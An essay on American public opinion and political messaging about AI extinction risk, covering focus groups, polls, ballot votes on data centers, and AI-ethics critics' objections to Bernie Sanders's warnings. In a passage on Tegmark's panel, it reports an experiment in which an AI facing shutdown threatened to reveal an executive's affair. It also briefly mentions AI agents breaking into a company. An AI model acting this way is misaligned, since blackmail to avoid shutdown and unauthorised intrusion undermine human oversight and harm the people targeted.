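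For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. It reports that this had "a sizable persuasive effect." Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. A danger that had sounded speculative in July now sounded real. People brought up *2001*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, partly because the new script admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood. This fits the Seismic Foundation's explanation that people need something familiar to compare a danger with.

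Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, and it gives no dial scores. The August script also changed several things at once. It dropped the executives, added the attack, acknowledged the resemblance to science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that AI is dehumanizing. Users of AI did not believe the first claim about themselves, and the second did much better, especially among liberals. More details of the attack had also become public. Since most participants had not heard of the attack, the new script probably mattered more than the news, but the test can't show which of the changes made the difference.

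The test also can't show whether the order matters. Engagious had expected that it would have to discuss current problems first to earn the audience's trust before raising catastrophe. It doesn't report trying the reverse order or the Hugging Face story alone, so the opening two minutes on jobs may have been essential or unnecessary.

In July, participants supported all six government measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The measures included federal safety tests, mandatory incident reports, a "kill switch" and more say for citizens over data centers. Campaigners who want only those policies may not need to mention extinction. The six measures did not include Sanders's ban on superintelligence, which would be much harder to justify to somebody who doubts that superintelligence is dangerous.

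Some liberals expected companies to flout regulations or officials to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. They were also more worried about China than liberals were, and most of the conservative men who feared that China would not restrain itself wanted a binding international agreement.

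Engagious also tested an opposing script with promises of longer lives, plentiful food and endlessly patient tutors for children. Participants didn't believe much of it. But progressives are more likely to hear the objection that extinction warnings are industry hype, which the opposing script seems not to have included. The liberals' approval is therefore weak evidence that the message would still persuade them after they heard an AI-ethics critic argue against it.

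### Populist videos and an anonymous senator

The best evidence that blaming companies changes votes comes from Blue Rose Research, a firm that works for Democrats. It combined experiments on more than 1,000 short videos from January 2025 to March 2026, measuring how much each one increased support for Democrats. The firm's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that populist videos about AI increased support more than videos on any other topic.

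According to its example script, AI will eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years, and "mega-corporations" plan to fire everyone and keep the profits. The script then promises a guaranteed job, health care and housing, paid for by the corporations and billionaires who profit from AI. The lines "They work for the bots. We work for you" appear near the end. The message is strongly anti-corporate, but the catastrophe it describes is unemployment. The experiments measured support for a party, and a viewer could decide to vote Democratic without becoming more worried about AI, let alone about extinction.

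The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors faster adoption of technology, attacked the research within days. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) argues that the 75 percent figure has no credible basis and that Blue Rose was "optimizing disinformation." It also objects to the survey questions. One asked people to choose between helping workers, even if that limited tech companies' profits, and helping companies, even if they eliminated jobs. ITIF says this choice assumes that workers and companies can't both gain.

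ITIF is right that the questions are loaded, and the jobs figure is indefensible. It would mean well over 100 million jobs in five years, more than the 97 million in ten years that Sanders's staff got from ChatGPT. But the objection to loaded wording applies much less to the video experiments, which were designed to test whether such wording works. It is unknown whether the same video would work without the false number.

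Blue Rose's own slides show how much wording matters. Asked about AI's future development, 44 percent of Americans were optimistic and 41 percent pessimistic. Asked about its long-term impact on society, only 18 percent were optimistic and 39 percent pessimistic, and many were unsure. A campaign could quote either result accurately, but the two would give very different impressions of public opinion.

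In their survey of nearly 6,200 Americans, Toscano and Stone showed voters statements by well-known people without saying who had made them. Forty-four percent agreed with a statement that AI was "operating to install a rich and powerful elite" and working against the working man. Fewer agreed with Sam Altman's praise of scientific progress (38 percent) or investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation (32 percent). Only a statement by Pope Leo XIV about moral discernment drew more agreement, at 60 percent.

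The attack on the elite came from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri. Removing his name helps separate people's response to the argument from their loyalty to its author, which few other tests have done. But the statement doesn't mention extinction, and people agree with a statement much more easily than they change their minds.

Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment that randomly varied a hypothetical candidate's party and position on AI, then asked whether the position made people more or less likely to vote for that candidate. The positions were on liability for harm to children, limits on state laws, and faster permits for power plants. Harris voters strongly favored Democrats who would regulate AI companies, and Trump voters favored Republicans who would do the same. The experiment shows that a policy can win votes, but not which argument for it works best.

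### The comparison that is missing

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly gave progressives either a plain extinction warning or the same warning with added material on jobs, monopoly or present harms. Researchers would need such an experiment to isolate the effect of the added material. There also seems to be no published experiment comparing an extinction warning that blames companies with one that doesn't. Psychologists have tested moral reframing (rewriting an argument to suit the audience's values) on subjects such as the environment, but apparently not on AI catastrophe.

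FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments whose method could also test messages about catastrophe. The experiments ran between July 2022 and March 2023 with 7,867 American adults, nearly half of whom were Democrats or leaned that way. Some participants read a short message for at least 30 seconds, others read nothing, and all of them then answered questions about AI and policy. But every message was about bias, such as one explaining that AI can amplify prejudice already present in its data. The last round ended in the month that the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, when few people outside the field were talking about extinction.

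A more recent experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), comes closer in subject. Participants answered questions before and after reading one of five packets of articles. One packet, labeled "Doomsday," emphasized severe risks to society, and the researchers included it to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all. They mainly wanted to know whether describing AI as if it were a person affects people's views, so the other packets don't supply the needed comparison. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on headlines also had no group that read about extinction and company power together.

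Liberals liked a message linking extinction to jobs, populist videos about jobs won votes for Democrats, and messages about extinction did badly when they competed with messages about jobs. Each finding is compatible with the view that linking extinction to jobs makes progressives more worried about extinction, but could also mean that audiences respond to the part about jobs and tolerate the rest.

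### What Democrats and liberals already think

Polls can't replace that experiment, but they do show the opinions campaigners start from. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about extinction rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45 to 44 percent. The two groups were about equally worried in 2023, so the issue was not naturally left-wing.

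Democrats' broader unease about AI began growing earlier. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 51 percent in 2025. Among Republicans, the share fell nine points between 2023 and 2025, to 50 percent.

Progressive politicians may have contributed to the rise in worry about extinction, but President Trump may have done more. He has embraced the industry, and people often react against the leader of the other party. In 2024, OpenAI's reputation was one point better among Republicans than among Democrats, according to Axios, but by May 2026 the gap was 12 points. Anthropic, which had fought the administration over surveillance and autonomous weapons, had a gap of one point. If Democrats distrust AI companies largely because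 Trump likes them, an anti-corporate message may work well now but become less persuasive under another president.

Other polls from 2026 confirm that Democrats are more worried and want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March for *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), and YouGov ran its survey for *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) in September. Tavern Research polled 2,257 likely voters for the advocacy group Demand Progress, as Common Dreams reported. The table compares their results with Blue Rose's. The groups differ between polls because some pollsters sort people by party and others by ideology or by their vote in 2024.

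| View | Democrats, liberals or Harris voters | Independents or swing voters | Republicans, conservatives or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 61% | – | 44% |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 77% | 72% | 53% |
| Worried about losing their job or hours to AI, among the employed (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 50% | 41% | 32% |
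| Trust AI companies to put enough priority on safety (Common Dreams) | 8% | 9% | 18% |
| America is rigged for the elite (Blue Rose Research) | 88% | 67% | 41% |
| Help workers who lose jobs to AI, even if it limits tech profits (Blue Rose Research) | 67% | 56% | 50% |

Harris and Trump voters differ most on whether the country is rigged, with a gap of 47 points. An anti-corporate frame therefore fits what nearly all Harris voters already think, but a sweeping attack on the elite would alienate many Trump voters, 47 percent of whom said things in America were mostly fair. A more specific demand divides voters less. Half of Trump voters chose workers over tech profits, and only 24 percent chose the companies. Distrust of the companies is already high in both parties.

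How partisan opinion on AI appears depends on what pollsters ask. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) describes AI as "not a polarized issue," but the share calling its risks very serious was 24 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans.

Democrats also have doubts about federal regulation as the remedy. In March 2025, Pew found that only 36 percent of them trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. More Democrats trusted the European Union than the United States. Some of this distrust probably reflects who was president, but it matches what liberals told Engagious. It is a problem for Sanders, who wants a new federal department to decide which systems companies may build.

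Worry about AI hasn't given the Democratic Party much of an advantage either. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported on September 15 that voters in a New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans slightly more on the issue. Sanders had announced his ban on superintelligence 12 days earlier. Few Democratic candidates had adopted his message, so the poll is weak evidence about what would happen if more did.

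### Superintelligence and the people who control it

*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a late-September survey of 1,000 registered voters by Bryson Gillette, a communications firm. Fifty-eight percent opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61 percent thought people would have little or no control over it. Because the question was about companies, some respondents may have been objecting to who would build the AI. Asking the same question about a public laboratory might have separated fear of the technology from distrust of its owners.

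Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 52 percent of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents. That favors messages that blame people, but respondents may have been thinking of terrorists or foreign governments rather than chief executives. Messages that blame only people also leave out the danger that worried a third of respondents more.

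The same poll found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Offered several choices about pace, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Because so many people already agree, campaigners may gain more by getting them to care enough to act than by trying to change their minds.

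### Worried, but about other things first

Quinnipiac also found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This can be consistent with the Seismic Foundation's ranking, in which extinction came last, because people can be concerned about extinction and still care more about five other things.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken from May 29 to June 3. Twenty-seven percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely, or a quarter of all voters, left AI out of their top two. The title's "don't care" is a little unfair to them, because a voter who can't pay the rent may have good reason to list housing first.

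Jain suggests that such opinions are theoretical and could change quickly once people see the effects in their own lives. Six weeks after the poll, Hugging Face disclosed the attack. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The poll shows that most Americans want both halves of the linked message, but not that control had risen in their priorities, since people could rate both goals highly.

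Some people reject extinction warnings because they have other priorities. In 2023, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the opinions of Americans who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. Earlier research had found that 59 percent of the public agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. The most common objection was that other problems were more important. Among those who disagreed, 36 percent mentioned it, and many of them named climate change. This is an everyday version of the distraction argument. A message that links AI catastrophe to these people's priorities might satisfy them. It could also annoy them, if they think that climate change or lost jobs are serious enough on their own.

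### The data center votes

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states could do something about AI by voting on local measures to restrict data centers, which takes more effort than answering a poll. CNBC counted 41 measures, according to Political Wire. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026) names Harwood, North Dakota, as the only place where the industry won.

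These results are better evidence of behavior than any survey that asks people what they would do. They show that Americans will vote against something AI companies want when it is on their local ballot, and that organizers can win such votes. They also suggest that worry about AI is strong enough to have political consequences.

The data center votes don't measure belief in extinction from AI. Opponents campaigned on electricity bills, water use and air pollution, which would trouble neighbors whatever the data center was used for. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone and someone who thinks it is overhyped could both vote against a data center. A voter who fears superintelligence might also vote for one if the town needs construction jobs and the company would otherwise build in the next county. The towns were not a random sample of the country, since a measure usually reaches the ballot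 where opponents are already organized.

The Annenberg survey suggests that the industry would have lost most of these votes even without any debate about extinction. In February and March, months before the Hugging Face attack and Sanders's proposed ban, 49 percent of Americans already opposed new data centers in their area and 21 percent supported them. If neutral people had stayed home, opponents would have won by 70 percent to 30.

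## How AI-ethics critics have responded to progressive extinction warnings

Several well-known AI-ethics critics dislike the reasons Bernie Sanders gives for his positions, which a politician has to explain but voters on a data center measure do not. These critics could criticize what he says, refuse to work with his allies, or stop supporting laws they would otherwise want. Criticism would harm Sanders less than losing allies or support for a bill.

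### Three reactions to one panel

Sanders's guests at his April 2026 panel on the "existential threat" of AI included Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal. Sanders put the extinction warning in anti-corporate terms, telling the audience that the richest and most powerful people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes."

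Five days later, Bender and Hanna mocked clips of the event in their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026). The show copies a television comedy whose hosts heckle bad films, so some of the scorn is part of the format. Their guest, Nathalie Maréchal, manages policy work at a Northeastern University institute on the internet and democracy but was speaking only for herself.

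Hanna noticed that Sanders had also talked about data centers and labor, but she called these "asides" in an event that was mainly about doom. Bender was suspicious of the anti-corporate frame. She said Krueger sounded as if he held the technology companies accountable, called this part of the "insidiousness," and guessed that it was how people like him had won Sanders over. She seemed to think blaming companies made an extinction warning more dangerous by making it more attractive to the left.

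A writer in Common Dreams shared much of Bender and Hanna's suspicion of the industry but approved of Sanders's approach. The writer argues that for a company seeking investors, "a rogue agent doubles as a press release," and praises Sanders for using an April event about extinction to list documented harms, such as lonely young people confiding in chatbots. Bender and Hanna had instead heard a speech mainly about extinction, with some discussion of labor.

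A few weeks before the panel, Maréchal had attended a press conference that Sanders held with leaders of unions for nurses, teachers, flight attendants and auto workers. She called it "really on point," although "a few doomer shibboleths" in his opening remarks made her raise her eyebrows. She was willing to overlook brief references to extinction at an event about labor, but she still objected to the panel, which focused on extinction and gave labor less attention. This difference in emphasis may not fully explain her reactions, since the events also had different speakers.

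### What they doubt about AI's power

Bender said on the podcast that artificial superintelligence is "never gonna happen." Hanna focused on the evidence people offer for rapid progress, using the example of SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real software problems. Anthropic's Claude 2 solved about 2 percent of them in late 2023, and its Claude Mythos Preview later solved 93.9 percent. Hanna objected that a high score doesn't show that a model can do the same work elsewhere, and Bender added that the answers might have been in the training data.

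Both are sensible objections to a benchmark, but neither explains away the results of late 2026. Claude could not have copied the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean community certified in November, because nobody had proved it before. The engineers who used AI to rewrite Bun and GitHub's coding agent were doing real work rather than taking a test.

The critics had a stronger case against a story that Tegmark told. In an experiment, an AI learned that an executive planned to shut it down at 5 p.m., found emails about his affair, and threatened to expose him. Maréchal asked whether there was any evidence that this had happened. Bender answered that Anthropic had been writing interactive fiction with Claude. Tegmark had called it an experiment, but he didn't explain that the researchers had made up the executive and the affair. A model's behavior in an invented scenario is some evidence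 of what it might do in a real one, but an audience should know which it is hearing about. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, so later warnings could cite a real incident.

Tegmark also told the audience to visit a zoo and notice that the smartest species is not in the cages. Hanna replied that intelligence doesn't make anyone dominate others, and that humans choose to put animals in cages. Bender pointed out that viruses and bacteria can kill us. Her example weakens the claim that intelligence is what makes something dangerous, but it doesn't show that AI is any safer, since a virus can kill people without a mind or a motive.

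Maréchal's complaint was more political. She said people who compare AI with nuclear weapons forget that everyone involved with the bomb understands that humans decide how to use it. In her view, warnings about a rogue superintelligence put "all the agency" in an imaginary being and none in the people who build it, sell it and profit from it. This was a fair criticism of some of the panel, but it applies much less to the ban on superintelligence that Sanders proposed in September, which clearly holds the people who build it responsible, with prison sentences of up to 20 years.

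Bender also doubted the comparison with arms treaties, because governments would be making promises about private companies instead of about their own weapons. Governments have already made such promises in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires members to control what private firms do with certain chemicals. International inspectors also visit commercial plants.

In *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI* (The Nation, 2026), Paris Marx, who hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, made a similar case against Sanders. Marx criticized a nine-minute video in which Sanders asked Claude about privacy, democracy and his own data center moratorium, and Claude mostly agreed with the views his questions implied. Marx took this as a sign that Sanders doesn't understand the technology, and asking a chatbot was certainly a poor way to find out whether a moratorium is a good idea. Marx also called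 chatbots "autocomplete on steroids," a phrase borrowed from the writer Ted Chiang, and said that the dangers Sanders repeats are not the real ones. The article came out on July 15, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

### Sanders's allies and their money

The critics distrust Sanders's advisers as much as their claims. Scherer objects to Sanders meeting with Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose research institute received early money from Peter Thiel, the libertarian billionaire and Trump donor. He supposes that Sanders sees an "alliance of convenience," since Sanders and Yudkowsky both support a moratorium on data centers.

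Thiel's donations help explain how a small group of writers became influential. They are weaker evidence of whose interests Yudkowsky serves now, because a technology investor would have little reason to fund his call for a worldwide, indefinite ban on the most advanced AI research.

Maréchal was more worried about current spending. She said effective altruists were pouring money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks, which gave people in Washington a motive to befriend them. In her view, progressives who did so were falling for the fallacy that "the enemy of my enemy is my friend," because effective altruists' fight against the technology industry's right wing did not make them allies of labor. Bender said that anyone who followed the money would see that neither side represented most people on the planet. Hanna and Maréchal also objected that the panel was all men.

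This matters to anyone deciding whether to join a coalition, even though it doesn't affect the probability of extinction. Suppose a union and an AI-safety group jointly support a bill with safety tests and limits on workplace surveillance. If Congress offers to pass only the safety tests, the safety group might accept, leaving the union without the surveillance limits. A union that can't predict what its partner would do has good reason to ask who funds the partner.

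### The TESCREAL critique

Much of this distrust goes back to a critique that Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping sets of beliefs:

- Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example to live indefinitely.
- Extropianism and cosmism are nearly the same, and look forward to settling space and creating minds very different from ours.
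- Singularitarianism is the expectation that people will build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Rationalism is a community that Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better.
- Effective altruism and longtermism supplied much of the moral outlook of AI safety.

Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say that racism, ableism and other attitudes from that movement remain widespread among the people building AGI, and lead them to build systems that harm marginalized groups and concentrate power. They also say that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps these people escape accountability. Gebru and Torres want researchers to stop trying to build a machine that does everything and instead build systems for defined tasks, which they can test for safety.

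People who accept this critique will not see Yudkowsky as an opponent of the AI companies. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute DAIR, cites Torres's judgment that effective altruists and "effective accelerationists," who want to develop AI as fast as possible, have "more or less identical" visions of the future and differ mainly over how quickly and carefully to get there. In October 2025 Truthdig introduced a review by Torres by charging that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares "hide their radical transhumanist agenda" behind concern about safety. According to Arc, one of Torres's reasons is that the two men think a benevolent superintelligence might be possible someday.

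People who want to ban superintelligence for now do differ from people who never want it. But that difference doesn't count against Sanders, whose ban would be permanent. On this point he is closer to Torres than to Yudkowsky.

Brennan replies in detail in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in the magazine Asterisk. Brennan grants that the label is useful to outsiders, much as a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will shape the future. But Brennan says that Torres uses the label as if everyone who holds one of the beliefs it covers held them all, although many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

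Brennan also argues that the real dispute is about facts. People who think AI could kill everyone within 30 years will worry about AI whatever their philosophy, and people who don't will worry more about climate change. This is mostly right for someone who puts the chance at 10 percent, since the danger to eight billion living people is reason enough to act. But at one in a million, philosophy matters a lot, because only someone who counts trillions of future lives would likely make AI risk a priority.

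Brennan replies mainly to Torres and does much less to answer the historical charge about eugenics. The best answer to that charge is that people can use a method or idea without sharing its founders' purposes. The eugenicists Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, for example, developed some of the statistical tools that researchers now use to show that an algorithm discriminates. Gebru and Torres also claim that the eugenicists' attitudes have survived, but that is a claim about particular people today and needs evidence about them.

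The critique is least useful for choosing between laws. It groups Yudkowsky, who would shut down the AI industry, with Andreessen, who would free it from regulation. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. If so, Torres and Yudkowsky want the same thing from Congress, at least for the next few decades.

### Who gets to speak for workers

Muldowney had already criticized Sanders in December 2025, after he wrote in The Guardian that a superintelligent AI might replace humans in control of the planet. She applauded his concern for workers but objected to his staff's decision to consult ChatGPT about workers' jobs. Sophie Song, a researcher and organizer, said on Bender and Hanna's podcast that one of labor's core demands is a say in how technology shapes work. Song found it absurd that a report about technology and workers had left workers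 out. Hanna asked why Sanders's staff believed the executives they quoted, whom she called "certified enemies of the working class."

Gebru's work helps explain why this omission bothers the critics so much. TIME reports that her institute studies the poorly paid workers the technology industry depends on, many of them in the Global South. She told the magazine that many would like to believe in a sentient machine with "no humans involved," which helps hide those workers. To her colleagues, a speech about machines that think for themselves can seem to hide them too.

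Sanders can answer this objection without changing his mind about extinction. He could ask warehouse workers and nurses to testify before he quotes another executive. The union press conference that Maréchal liked was a step in that direction.

### What the critics still support

The critics kept supporting policies that they wanted for other reasons, even when they disliked Sanders's arguments for them.

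| Critic | Main objection to Sanders's approach | What the critic still supports |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna | It treats an imaginary danger as the main one | Local campaigns against data centers |
| Maréchal | It helps effective altruists and shifts blame to machines | The message of his event with union leaders |
| Marx | It repeats the industry's exaggerated claims | A moratorium on data centers |
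| Muldowney | It relies on chatbots and executives instead of workers | A 32-hour week, profit-sharing, pensions and a robot tax |

The clearest case is Marx, who rejects the extinction claim but still calls a moratorium on data centers "essential." Marx wants other politicians to copy Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who has warned about the AI bubble and chatbots that feed people's delusions, and has worked with deepfake victims.

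The two sponsors differ, but less sharply than this contrast suggests. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) announced on June 24 that she had nine cosponsors. The House bill's summary says that AI products must not threaten "long-term economic and social stability," where the Senate bill has "the future of humanity." But Ocasio-Cortez also used the announcement to repeat her phrase about the "existential harm" AI does to society. A critic who wants the moratorium could presumably interpret that phrase as meaning something other than extinction.

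The critics are less willing to support measures justified mainly as protection against extinction. Hanna complained that SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk, had "foreclosed" other policy on discrimination, labor and data transparency. California's record in 2024 only partly supports this. A bill against discrimination by automated systems stalled, though not necessarily because of SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on training-data transparency the day before he vetoed SB 1047.

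The podcast and Marx's article appeared before Sanders proposed to ban superintelligence, so they don't show what these critics think of the ban. Someone who is sure superintelligence is impossible might consider the ban pointless but still support the pause on training large models. Newport takes a similar position in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, arguing that pursuing superintelligence makes the laboratories reckless.

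### Who signed, and with whom

Maréchal is the only one of these critics who explicitly argued against cooperation. She said people in progressive nonprofits keep telling her to make "common cause" with those who fear extinction, arguing that the same policies would help with discrimination, poverty and catastrophe. She called this impossible "because the X-risk thing is made up," so a civil-rights group would have to invent reasons why its proposals helped.

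A group can sign a joint demand without endorsing its partners' reasons. More than 40 organizations did so in 2026, when the Economic Policy Institute and others asked Congress to protect workers from harmful uses of AI. The signatories included Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects, and TechTonic Justice, which helps low-income people fight automated decisions. Encode AI, which had backed SB 1047, also signed. The letter did not mention extinction. The Future of Life Institute joined after the organizers had sent the letter to Congress, so the earlier signatories did not choose it as a partner, though they had chosen to appear beside Encode.

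The campaigns against superintelligence ask more of AI-ethics critics. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* makes a single demand, the conditional prohibition that Sanders quoted in his March bill. It has more than 71,000 signatures. An institute newsletter highlighted eight Nobel laureates and scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories, but neither their names nor the total shows how many people in AI ethics signed.

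In contrast, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* surrounds the same demand with 32 other principles on matters such as monopolies, privacy, children and legal liability. It is a linked message in the form of a petition, and it attracted some people and groups who work on present harms:

- Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, who co-founded the AI Now Institute.
- Tech Justice Law, whose director, Meetali Jain, also signed.
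- TechEquity and the consumer group Public Citizen.
- The legal director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, who signed as an individual.

As of May 2026, the list of signatories did not include Gebru, Torres, Bender, Hanna, AI Now, DAIR or Data & Society. They may have refused, may not have been asked, or may rarely sign such documents. Those who did sign may have cared mainly about the other 32 principles, but they were willing to sign a document that calls for a ban on superintelligence and that Steve Bannon also signed.

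Accepting the TESCREAL critique doesn't always rule out signing the declaration either. The research and design group Globaïa signed it and also published *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a sympathetic account of Gebru and Torres's argument.

The data center moratorium has attracted different supporters, including the American Association of University Professors. It endorsed the bill and said it was joining the nurses' union in resisting reckless uses of AI, and in its announcement it referred to the safety of "local communities and humanity." AI-safety advocates have been less comfortable with the moratorium. The week after Sanders announced the moratorium, the newsletter Transformer wrote in *AI populism's safety problem* that the rise of AI populism was "not quite working out" as these advocates might have hoped.

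### How many people the critics speak for

Bender, Hanna, Maréchal, Marx and Muldowney are not independent of one another. Muldowney writes for Bender and Hanna's newsletter, and Maréchal was their guest. The earlier count of conference papers found 7,264 authors who had written only about AI ethics. Even if all five were among them, they would make up less than 0.1% of that group.

People who strongly dislike Sanders's warnings are more likely to record an hour of audio about them than people who mildly approve or don't care. The research literature is much less hostile, and very few of the papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study contained attempts to discredit the other field. AlgorithmWatch takes a position in between. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the organization takes long-term risks seriously but that "outsized attention"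 to superintelligence gets in the way of governing the powerful models that already exist.

A few prominent critics can still have influence out of proportion to their number. Journalists quote them, and Maréchal thinks a list of failed predictions could persuade congressional staff, who might then persuade their bosses. But her own complaints suggest that her view is not typical. She said that "way too many people in DC" accept the case for an alliance, and that people in progressive nonprofits keep urging one on her.
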